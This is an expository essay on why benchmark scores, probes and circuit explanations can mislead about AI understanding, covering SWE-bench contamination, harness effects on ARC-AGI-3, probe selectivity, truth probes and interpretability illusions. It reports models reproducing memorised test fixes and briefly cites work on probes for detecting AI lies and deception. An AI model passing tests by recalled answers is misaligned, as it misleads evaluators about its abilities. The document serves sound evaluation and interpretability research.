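OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the automated tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't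 in the description. For example, one task's description covered a single fault, but its tests also covered two others.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% rate of flawed tasks doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If the other tasks are fair, a programmer who solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left for honest improvement.

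A model can get past some of the flawed tests if it has seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which wasn't clear from the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score's rise over the previous six months.

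OpenAI had GPT-5 try to draw memorised material out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code. This shows that newer and stronger models were also trained on test material, but not how much of each model's score depends on it.

The two errors push a score in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Of two equally good models, the one that remembers more of the fixes will score higher. The tests were flawed even though experts had already reviewed this set. OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set were broken too.

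### One model, two scores

Even without contamination or faulty marking, a score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

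ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for the same model under two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. Neither harness includes instructions on how a game works.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
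| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is about as large at the same level. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

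The harness can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On that standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

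ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because a future system with general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI thinks tests should match the way people use its models. Both aims are reasonable, and which score is better to use depends on the claim. The 99.9% score is better evidence that Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, because the adapter supplies memory but no solutions. The 62.7% score counts against the claim that Astra can do this whatever software surrounds it.

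Astra's results are also some of the best behavioural evidence that a recent model can succeed at unfamiliar tasks. The games in this part of the test aren't public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, although developers can practise on 25 public ones. ARC Prize itself warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting results for several harnesses, as ARC Prize now does, but they can't know that they have found the best one. In early July 2026, someone could easily have blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a limit of the model, when two settings were responsible for much of it.

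### Testing the tests

People who favour behavioural evidence could try to show that these errors are manageable by testing models with known flaws. Researchers could train one model on a test's answers, train another on data in which a shortcut always works, and run a capable model in a harness that discards its memory. Testers would then judge from the outputs alone which models had the ability. Zhang and colleagues did a small part of this when they checked GSM1k on two models that hadn't seen GSM8K.

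Suppose the testers examined 100 models that lacked the ability and passed none of them. They could then be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was below 3%, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. If they also passed 85% of the models that had the ability, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.85/0.03, or about 28. These figures would apply only to the kinds of flaw the researchers had planted, and real models may have others.

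If two teams independently write new tests of the same ability, a model's score on one should also predict its score on the other to within sampling error, even when the harness changes. The strongest models of 2024 came close on school maths, scoring nearly the same on GSM8K and GSM1k. Coding tests are further from meeting this standard, since auditors found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and then in the set that OpenAI had recommended to replace it.

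## How probes can mislead

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy on labelled examples, but high accuracy can mislead, just as a model's high test score can. The probe may itself compute the property rather than read it from the model, detect information that the model never uses, or detect something that only correlates with the property. Low accuracy can also mislead if the researcher looked for a concept that the model doesn't use.

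### When the probe learns the task itself

Activations usually identify the word being processed, so a flexible probe can memorise a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe could learn to label "verb" without using anything the model has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this capacity. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that isn't a transformer, with probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "the" might count as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember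 its tag. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scores each tag with a weighted sum of the activations. The other probes in the table first pass the activations through one or two hidden layers of their own, which lets them learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
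| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the larger ones could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so their accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and made the probe much more selective. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real tags, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

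Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify from it.

Two papers criticise control tasks, which give each word a single random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a language model can't help predict random tags. Its method, which prompts the model for the tag, scored 74.5% on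 them, so it looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The model's activations can help because they carry the word's identity, which determines the tag in a control task.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. Suppose Alice has the activations and the correct tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so the total number of bits has to account for it.

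One way to count it is to send the tags in growing blocks. Alice sends a small first block without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With K possible tags and t tags in the first block,

description length = t × log₂(K) + the sum of −log₂(p) over all later tags

If the activations have a simple relation to the tags, the probe learns it early and all the later tags take fewer bits to encode. The tags keep needing many bits for much longer if the probe has to memorise each word separately. A second version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe.

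Without any compression, the roughly 950,000 tags in the ELMo experiment would take about 5,100 kilobits. Using ELMo's first layer and the second version of the description-length measure, Voita and Titov needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for random ones. The accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. At the level below, where ELMo represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description length, at 163 kilobits against 267. Of the ten probe designs they tried at this level, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the description length was never shorter for the random tags.

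Description length doesn't settle every comparison between trained and random layers. When Voita and Titov randomised the weights of every layer above the word level, a probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The description length was 273 kilobits for the randomised network and 209 for the trained one, so much of what the probe used was available without training those layers. On the task of judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the two versions of the measure gave conflicting results about whether the trained second layer was better than a random one.

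### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks on only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help these networks choose an answer.

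They then trained probes to tell past from present tense using the networks' activations. Probes on the networks that had seen only the past tense were right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained with the same amount of ordinary data were right 80% to 83% of the time. They tested the probes on verbs that weren't in the probes' training data, so memorised labels couldn't explain the result.

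Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%. The remaining information suggests that networks also pick up properties incidentally. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance.

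These networks were small and weren't transformers, but the experiment shows that a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. A similar experiment is harder to run on a large language model, because almost any property of a text might help to predict some next word.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still name the words in a sentence. The words were visible in the input, and BERT got 94% right before any removal. Because any deletion might do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for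 comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
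| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase boundaries and parts of speech were both easy to decode. BERT did no worse without phrase boundaries, but removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but this is much less certain because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm as removing grammatical relations.

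Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance, though six is too few to measure a correlation well. The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict words hidden from it, as in its original training, removing phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random removals lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last, where the researchers intervened.

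Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's representations, but this can also remove other properties correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to BERT and retraining its final step. This restored its accuracy fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations. Amnesic probing is therefore a better test of whether a model uses a property than probe accuracy is, although interventions can also produce artefacts.

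### Tracking something that accompanies truth

A probe may also find information that the model uses but the researcher misidentifies. For instance, a truth probe should reverse its classification when someone adds "not" to a sentence, but Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed this test when Levinstein and Herrmann ran it.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest how this can happen. A model might encode both whether a statement is true and whether the things it mentions are closely associated, as Paris and France are. The table gives each property an invented value of +1 or −1, and the last column shows the output of a probe that adds them.

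| Statement | True? | Closely associated? | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Germany | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Truth and association always agree in the affirmative statements, so a probe trained on them could learn to use either one or a mix. The sum of the two separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly but is useless for the negated statements, where the two always disagree. A probe that gives more weight to association than to truth would get every negated statement wrong.

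A probe meant to detect truth can also pick up how probable a text is. For affirmative statements about the locations of cities, the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth, but for the negated versions the correlation was −0.63. The negative correlation makes sense because the model rates "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false.

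Marks and Tegmark therefore trained some of their probes on statements together with their negations, so that association no longer correlated with truth. They also used translations and comparisons of numbers to test whether a probe trained on one subject worked on another. In the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction, and true and false "smaller than" statements separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-weight version, both kinds separated along the same direction. They conclude that large enough models have a general, linear representation of truth.

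Their interventions support this. The directions that most affected the model's answers came from a simple method, which subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes made this way were about as accurate as probes from other methods, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction it finds.

The two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found could cause the same failure. If truth is +1 or −1 and polarity is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, a probe that mixes the two directions in effect reads

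score = truth × (a + b × polarity)

where a and b are the weights it gives to the general and the polarity-dependent direction. With affirmative statements alone, training can't separate a from b. If b is larger than a, every verdict on a negated statement comes out backwards. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe isolate the general direction, which, as Friedman and Duede report, also works for new statements and unseen topics.

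The probes therefore probably failed on negated sentences at least partly because of their training data, so the failure wasn't good evidence that models lack a representation of truth. But the replies also show how easily a probe can seem to detect truth when it doesn't. Negation was obvious to vary only in hindsight, and researchers can't be sure they have thought of every other property that correlates with truth.

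### Asking for the wrong concept

Training a probe on negations doesn't rule out that it has found "widely believed" instead of "true", because "Paris is not in Germany" is as widely believed as "Paris is in France". Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements so they could be confident that the model knew the answers. In a dataset like that, whether a statement is true nearly always matches whether it is widely believed. If the two labels differ for only 10 statements in 1,000, a probe that tracks popular belief will be right about truth 99% of the time.

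Researchers can use common misconceptions to test whether a probe tracks truth or what most people believe. It is harder to test whether it tracks truth or what experts believe, because the labels usually come from experts. Researchers could use facts that no expert has considered, such as where a character in a newly written story left her keys. But if the probe then failed, it might be because the model encodes facts in a story differently from facts about geography.

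A probe can predict answers to ordinary factual questions about equally well whether it has found the concept of truth or of popular belief. Its success on those questions therefore does not show that the model distinguishes what is true from what people say, since the model might encode only popular belief.

Probing for the wrong concept can also produce a false negative. A researcher who had labelled Othello pieces only as black and white would have concluded that simple probes couldn't read the board. Levy and Geva's probes for a number's overall value failed, but their probes for its separate digits worked well. Elazar and colleagues write that a model can't be using information if a probe for it does no better than guessing, but this is true only if the probe was trained to detect the right concept and could read it in the form the model stores it.

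This makes it hard to choose a probe. When Hewitt and Liang used ELMo's activations to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, their simplest probe got 89.0% right and one with two hidden layers got 93.9%. The simple probe may have missed information that the flexible one could reach. But the flexible probe also got 92.0% on the control task, so some of its lead may come from memorisation. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should weigh accuracy and complexity together, because it is easy to get an impressive result on either one alone.

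### Probes of recent models

Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning the activation occurred.

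To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. They scored each probe by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. If a control probe scores 0.5, a lead of 0.284 puts the main probe at about 0.78. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, though both models are small by the standards of 2026.

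*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether truth directions stay consistent across logical transformations and question answering. Friedman and Duede think work since the original failure suggests that many worries about negation can be overcome. Detecting lies is harder than detecting truth, because a lie also depends on what the speaker believes and intends. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) covers spurious correlations and failures during role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours probes for particular kinds of deception over a single general probe.

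Better practice has probably reduced memorisation more than the other three faults. Researchers can use linear probes, control tasks and test words that the probe hasn't seen, all of which require few resources. They can also check whether a model uses the decoded information, if they have the weights and a sound intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for studying models' internals, including amnesic probing, causal probing and control tasks. Correlates are a more persistent problem because each new test removes only the ones that somebody has thought of. Probing for the wrong concept is the hardest fault to fix, because a larger dataset labelled in the same way will leave the same concepts confused.

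### What a probe result needs

A probe result is evidence about whether a model understands something only if the result would probably have been different for a model without that understanding. For example, a model might be said to keep track of what characters in a story believe. Suppose a probe uses the model's activations to predict where a character named Maxi thinks his chocolate is, and is right 95% of the time.

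The researchers should report how the same probe does on random labels and on an untrained network of the same design. They should also test it on stories with new names, objects and hiding places. Without these checks, the 95% may reflect what the probe itself learned.

Researchers also need stories that separate Maxi's belief from the features that usually accompany it. In the standard story, Maxi believes the chocolate is in the place mentioned first, so a probe could succeed by detecting the order of mention. If Maxi watches someone move the chocolate, or a friend tells him about the move, his belief changes but the order of mention doesn't. Researchers should say in advance which other concepts would fit their labels, and include stories in which those concepts and belief would give different labels.

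Finally, the researchers need to show that the model uses what the probe found. Changing the encoded belief should change the model's answer about where Maxi will look, but not its answer about where the chocolate is. It should also have more effect than an equally large change in a random direction. If the probe finds nothing, they should try other concepts and more flexible probes before concluding that the model doesn't track beliefs.

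A result that meets these conditions would be good evidence that the model represents and uses characters' beliefs in the kinds of stories tested. Supporting the claim that it understands other people's beliefs in general would require similar results from other settings, such as conversations in which nobody asks about beliefs directly.

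## How interventions and circuit explanations can mislead

Researchers turned to interventions because a probe can't show whether a model uses the decoded information. Interventions also help separate a property from its correlates, because changing a correlate instead will usually change the output differently.

An intervention puts the network into a state it may never reach on its own, and researchers often search an enormous number of possible interventions for one that works. Either problem can produce the predicted result even when the hypothesis is false. An interpretability illusion is an account of a model's internals that passes the usual checks but is wrong about how the model works.

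### Swapping one variable between two runs

Researchers can test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm with a kind of patching called an interchange intervention. They copy only the state that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables from a source run into a base run. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), using a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z. It should answer "yes" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise.

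One hypothesis is that the network works out whether w = x, works out whether y = z, and then compares the results. For the base input A, A, B, C, the first is true and the second is false, so the answer is "no". In the source input D, E, F, F, w = x is false. If researchers copy the "w = x" state from the source run into the base run, both should now be false and the answer should change to "yes". They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate

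interchange intervention accuracy = swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts / all swaps

It can be hard to find the state to copy. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 1 for true or 0 for false. The first neuron computes 0.94p − 0.34q, the second computes 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. It is right for all four inputs. Suppose we think the first neuron holds p. We take the base p = 0, q = 1 and copy in the first neuron's value from the source p = 1, q = 1, which is 0.60. If that neuron held p, the network would now answer "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false". The network does contain p, but each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates them, and swaps along the rotated axes always work.

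Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer and an algorithm, then use the algorithm to calculate the right output for many swaps. They keep the network's weights fixed and use gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to adjust the rotation until swapping the chosen coordinates gives as many of those outputs as possible. They must choose how many coordinates to swap, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that learns this number.

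With DAS, Geiger and colleagues reached an accuracy of 100% both on the network with four items and on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". In the language model, the variable they swapped was whether the first word implies the second. When they tested a more detailed hypothesis, however, they found that the state consisted of separate representations of the two words, so it encoded which words they were and not the relation between them. The states for w = x and y = z in the four-item network could not be split up in this way. The perfect score on the language model therefore did not show that the state had been labelled correctly.

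### A route that the model doesn't use

DAS selects directions for their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can therefore select a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the model is doing the John and Mary task, in which it must predict the name that occurs only once. Activation a is +1 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second, but no later part of the network depends on a. Later parts do depend on b. A positive b would make the model act as if the repeated name came first, and a negative b as if it came second. But b is 0 for every real sentence, because the model represents the order elsewhere.

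We now patch from a source with activations (1, 0) into a base with activations (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0). Patching along a direction v of length 1 adds only the part of the difference that lies along v:

change = (difference · v) × v

For the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, the product in brackets is 2/√2 = √2, so the change is √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The patched activations are (0, 1).

| What we patch | Activations afterwards | Effect on the output |
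| --- | --- | --- |
| a and b together | (1, 0) | None |
| a only | (1, 0) | None |
| b only | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | Changes as predicted |

The diagonal contains information because it includes a, and it affects the output because it includes b. Intervening along it works for every pair of sentences, including new ones, so testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem. But the model never uses this route itself, because b changes only when someone intervenes on it.

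Makelov and colleagues found much the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The layer has 3,072 internal activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. They also searched the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and a higher figure means it reversed the preference.

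| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that DAS found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

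In the MLP layer, intervening on one direction had a much larger effect than intervening on the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, intervening on the direction and on the whole stream had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding an effective direction in that layer is therefore poor evidence that training built anything there.

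They saw the same pattern with facts. They could make a larger model, GPT2-XL, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by patching a single direction. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They think this explains why other researchers could edit a fact by changing a layer that didn't seem to store it.

They advise patching the whole component as well as the direction, repeating the patch without the disconnected part, and searching in the residual stream where possible. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last word of a sentence has to pass through the residual stream, so no other route bypasses a patch there.

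### The reply from the developers of the method

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main results for GPT-2, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They object to calling the MLP result an illusion.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part of a direction can make a good explanation look bad. They use a tiny network from the original paper, which turns its input x into the three activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Both groups take the third activation to carry the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third activation changes the output to 5. Removing the disconnected part of that activation's direction leaves (0, 0.4,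 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so the third activation would count as an illusion.

This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and the third activation passes. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they say it would strengthen it. But in this network the rescaled test also passes the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, because the output depends on only one direction and both candidates leave the same remainder. So the test isn't always reliable, and it needs the comparison with the whole component.

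Wu and colleagues also consider 4% too low to count as a finding, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right and their own studies often reach much higher accuracies, such as 85% for the model Alpaca. They distrust the preference-based measure because it would treat a drop from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name as a reduction of about 50%, even though no answer changed. They are right about that case, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

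Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce the source's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. They recommend fitting DAS to many examples and testing it on others. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does this, with 10,000 swaps for training and separate ones for testing. The recommendation doesn't affect the result for names, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested that direction on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

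The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of a model's computation. In the invented layer above, the later parts of the network depend on b, and

b = ½(a + b) − ½(a − b)

We could therefore say that the layer has two routes, a + b and a − b, which both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. The diagonal patch changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues regard such findings as real facts about how a network represents things. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are hard to tell apart. But they argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such cancelling routes, even with random weights, and they doubt that all those layers take part in the task. Their view seems better for claims about understanding, because a route that cancels out on every real input explains none of the model's real answers.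 Wu and colleagues are right, though, that the patch shows what the network could do if something disturbed it.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

To explain a circuit, researchers also have to work out what its parts stand for. They often do this by looking at the inputs that activate a part most strongly, which can mislead them even when the part does affect the output.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and recorded the activations they produced in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the most activating ones described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.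 A researcher who used only one of these sources could have confidently mislabelled the neuron.

Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or direction, or had been chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

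Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction lie in a different part of the space for each source. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so extreme sentences that lie close together tend to share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Finally, people are good at seeing patterns, although some see them more readily than others.

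Some directions had a stable meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent along each neuron's direction. They did for 23% to 30% of the combinations of word and neuron within a single source, but for only 1.9% in all four sources. The study covers whole-sentence activations in one older model and examines earlier layers only informally. Researchers can easily apply its remedy to newer models too, by testing a label on several datasets and checking whether random directions get equally convincing labels. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) similarly warns about simplified versions of a model.

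### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well another language model can explain its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether this score would be lower for a network that had learned nothing.

They compared trained Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with several random versions. Some used the weights from before training. Others had their trained weights replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of each word's initial vector, so the same word got a different vector each time it occurred.

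The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in other examples activated the feature. In many settings, random and trained networks had similar scores, especially for the larger models. Only the noise control scored close to chance. In these settings, a high average score therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence of understanding, because a random network, which understands nothing, also gets a high score.

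In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than those in earlier layers, while in random models most features still responded to only one word or a few. Such features are easy to explain, and a network can have them without training because even random weights turn the same word into similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text, but they leave the cause open.

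The result doesn't apply to every network. Heap and colleagues mention a study of models trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones, and another in which explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. They recommend always including a random network as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) revisits random baselines. This doubt applies less to the Golden Gate Bridge feature than to most, because the feature responds to text in several languages and to pictures, which have no single word in common.

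### One network, many explanations

Even if an explanation passes every check, a different explanation may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and applied the field's own criteria for a good explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

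- Several circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour.
- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests.
- One algorithm could match different subspaces of the network.

A network could compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These two algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. Researchers swap a network's intermediate values to test which algorithm it uses, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could pass this test.

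These networks have very few possible inputs, so there is little data to rule out a candidate. Researchers can run far more varied tests on a large language model, but it also has vastly more possible circuits, too many to list, so it is unclear whether the ambiguity is better or worse in large models. The ambiguity is sometimes harmless, because two explanations may describe the same process in different detail. It matters for an understanding claim when one explanation involves a general procedure and the other a set of narrow rules. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Researchers can also look for inputs or swaps for which the remaining explanations predict different results.

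A more general problem comes from the mapping between an algorithm and a network. DAS restricts the mapping to rotations, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method with any learnable function that can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a mapping of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm to any network. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs stay distinct in every layer and that every layer can still lead to any possible output.

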